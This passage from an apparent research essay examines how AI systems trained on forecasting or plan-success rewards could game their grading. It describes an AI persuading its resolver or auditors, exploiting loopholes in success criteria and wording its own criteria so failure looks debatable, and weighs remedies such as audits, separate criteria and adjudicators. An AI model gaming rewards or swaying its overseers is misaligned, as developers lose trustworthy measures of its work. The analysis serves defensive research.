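Finally, a system might argue for the answer that would earn it a better grade. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had people in the UK discuss a policy with an AI model or a human persuader. The humans included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had prepared in advance and could win cash bonuses. Compared with a chat about a neutral topic, the elite debaters shifted opinions by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and the AI models shifted them by 4.6 points more. In another experiment, AI was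 more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at raising money for charity.

The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much it could write. It replied almost instantly, averaging 294 words, while the debaters took about a minute and a half and averaged 54. When the researchers held the AI to about the same length and speed, it did no better than coached debaters.

The people in these conversations were members of the public discussing policy, whereas a resolver has written criteria, can check the evidence, and may hear from the other side. No experiment has tested an AI system arguing over how a question should resolve. In Kota's related study, models read one another's reasoning before voting, but they had nothing to gain from either answer. Hackenburg and colleagues mention the risk that AI systems could sway the people who audit them, but they didn't test it.

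The incentive to argue about how a question resolves varies a lot. For a forecaster who said 90%, the two possible Brier penalties differ by 0.8, so an argument that raises the chance of a Yes resolution by 10 percentage points lowers the expected penalty by 0.08, about three times the average improvement in Turtel and colleagues' 2025 experiment. But if only 2% of questions are open to argument, the average gain across all questions is 0.0016. For a system whose whole reward depends on one disputed plan, persuasion could raise the reward far more than doing a better job.

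### When forecasting is hard to game

Bosse and colleagues call forecasting "a robust and ungameable measure of general intelligence". For a system that only forecasts, this is close to true under certain conditions:

- the forecasts come before the outcome, and no later information leaks in;
- someone else writes the questions, and each one can resolve either way by the same date;
- the forecaster can't affect the events or communicate with the resolver;
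- the resolver's mistakes are rare and hard to predict;
- there are many questions, and they don't all depend on the same few events.

Bosse and colleagues' test met most of these conditions. Their agents gathered evidence in October 2025, before most of the answers were available, and the questions covered subjects from court cases to hurricanes. Stronger models also did better, as they should if the test measures ability. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a lower Brier score than the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash (0.165 against 0.179). Extra research seemed to help too. When Gemini 3 Pro was given research on related smaller questions, its score on a sample of 500 questions improved from 0.141 to 0.132.

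The models in that test hadn't trained on its resolver's answers. If a developer used those answers as rewards, the next model could learn the resolver's habits, which would make the same test easier to game.

Results from training are still encouraging. The model in *Future-as-Label* learned from questions that one AI system had resolved, and it improved on Metaculus questions that people had written and resolved. If it had learned only the AI resolver's quirks, most of that improvement should have disappeared. Chandak and colleagues similarly found that training on forecasts improved their model's calibration on tests of science and general knowledge. However, *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that nobody has tested this model in real-money trading or expert tournaments.

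These tests also can't support a claim as broad as "general intelligence". *Pitfalls* counts 6,402 questions in one forecasting benchmark, of which 3,220 came from a single database of armed conflicts and followed one of two templates. A model could do well on half the benchmark by learning to forecast one kind of statistic.

### Remedies and their costs

The simplest protection is to keep the forecaster's arguments away from the resolver, as Turtel and colleagues did in *Future-as-Label*. This has little downside when the system only has to submit a probability, but more when it has found evidence that the resolver missed, such as a document that settles the question. Developers could let it submit sources without commentary, though it could still leave out those that count against its forecast. A strict word limit might also help, since the AI persuaders lost their advantage over experts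 when they had to be brief. Even then, they were about as persuasive as coached debaters.

Developers can have several people independently write success criteria for plans and require each plan to meet them all. Suppose 2% of plans exploit each of two sets of criteria. With only one set, the chance that at least one of 100 plans exploits it is 87%. With both sets, if their loopholes are unrelated, only 0.04% of plans exploit both, and the chance falls to 4%. If half of the plans that exploit the first set also exploit the second, the chance is still 63%. This could easily happen if both writers relied on the same hospital database. Extra criteria also reject good plans. If four sets each independently reject 5% of good plans, about 19% of good plans will be rejected by at least one.

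Another option is to audit a random sample of plans thoroughly and penalize any exploitation found. If a loophole adds 0.5 to the reward, and auditors check 1% of plans and recognize the loophole in 80% of the checked plans that use it, the penalty must exceed 0.5 / (0.01 × 0.8) = 62.5 to outweigh the gain on average. Penalties that large and rare would probably make training unstable. Turtel and colleagues had difficulty stabilizing their 2025 training even though the penalty for a forecast never exceeded 1.

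Audits are more useful for finding loopholes so that developers can fix the criteria. If 2% of plans use a loophole, a random sample of 100 plans has an 87% chance of including at least one that does. An expert needed 13 minutes for one of Bosse and colleagues' questions, and at that rate 100 checks would take about 22 hours. Checking whether a hospital plan really helped patients would take much longer.

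Developers can also write down the purpose of the criteria and name a person to decide cases where the wording conflicts with it. This deals with unforeseen loopholes. But if 2% of the attempts in a run like Afifi and colleagues' needed a decision, the adjudicator would have about 340 cases, or more than 70 hours of work at the same pace. The model could also learn the adjudicator's preferences instead of the stated purpose, and if it can address the adjudicator directly, it only has to persuade that one person.

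The last remedy is to withhold the reward when resolvers disagree. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel and colleagues similarly discarded questions that their resolver couldn't answer with high confidence. This removes many bad answers, but not the mistakes that all the resolvers share. It can also distort forecasts in the same way as annulment. If an event has a 20% chance of happening, and the resolvers agree 95% of the time when it happens but only 50% of the time when it doesn't, the model learns to forecast 32%.

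A system that writes its own criteria could protect itself from bad grades by wording them so that success is obvious but failure is debatable. Afifi and colleagues dealt with a related problem, agents that never submit a forecast, by giving those agents a reward of 0.55. Any agent can earn 0.75 by forecasting 50%, so they had no incentive to stall. Developers could likewise give a plan with a disputed outcome no more reward than a failed plan. An honest system would then sometimes lose its reward for reasons it couldn't control, such as missing data.
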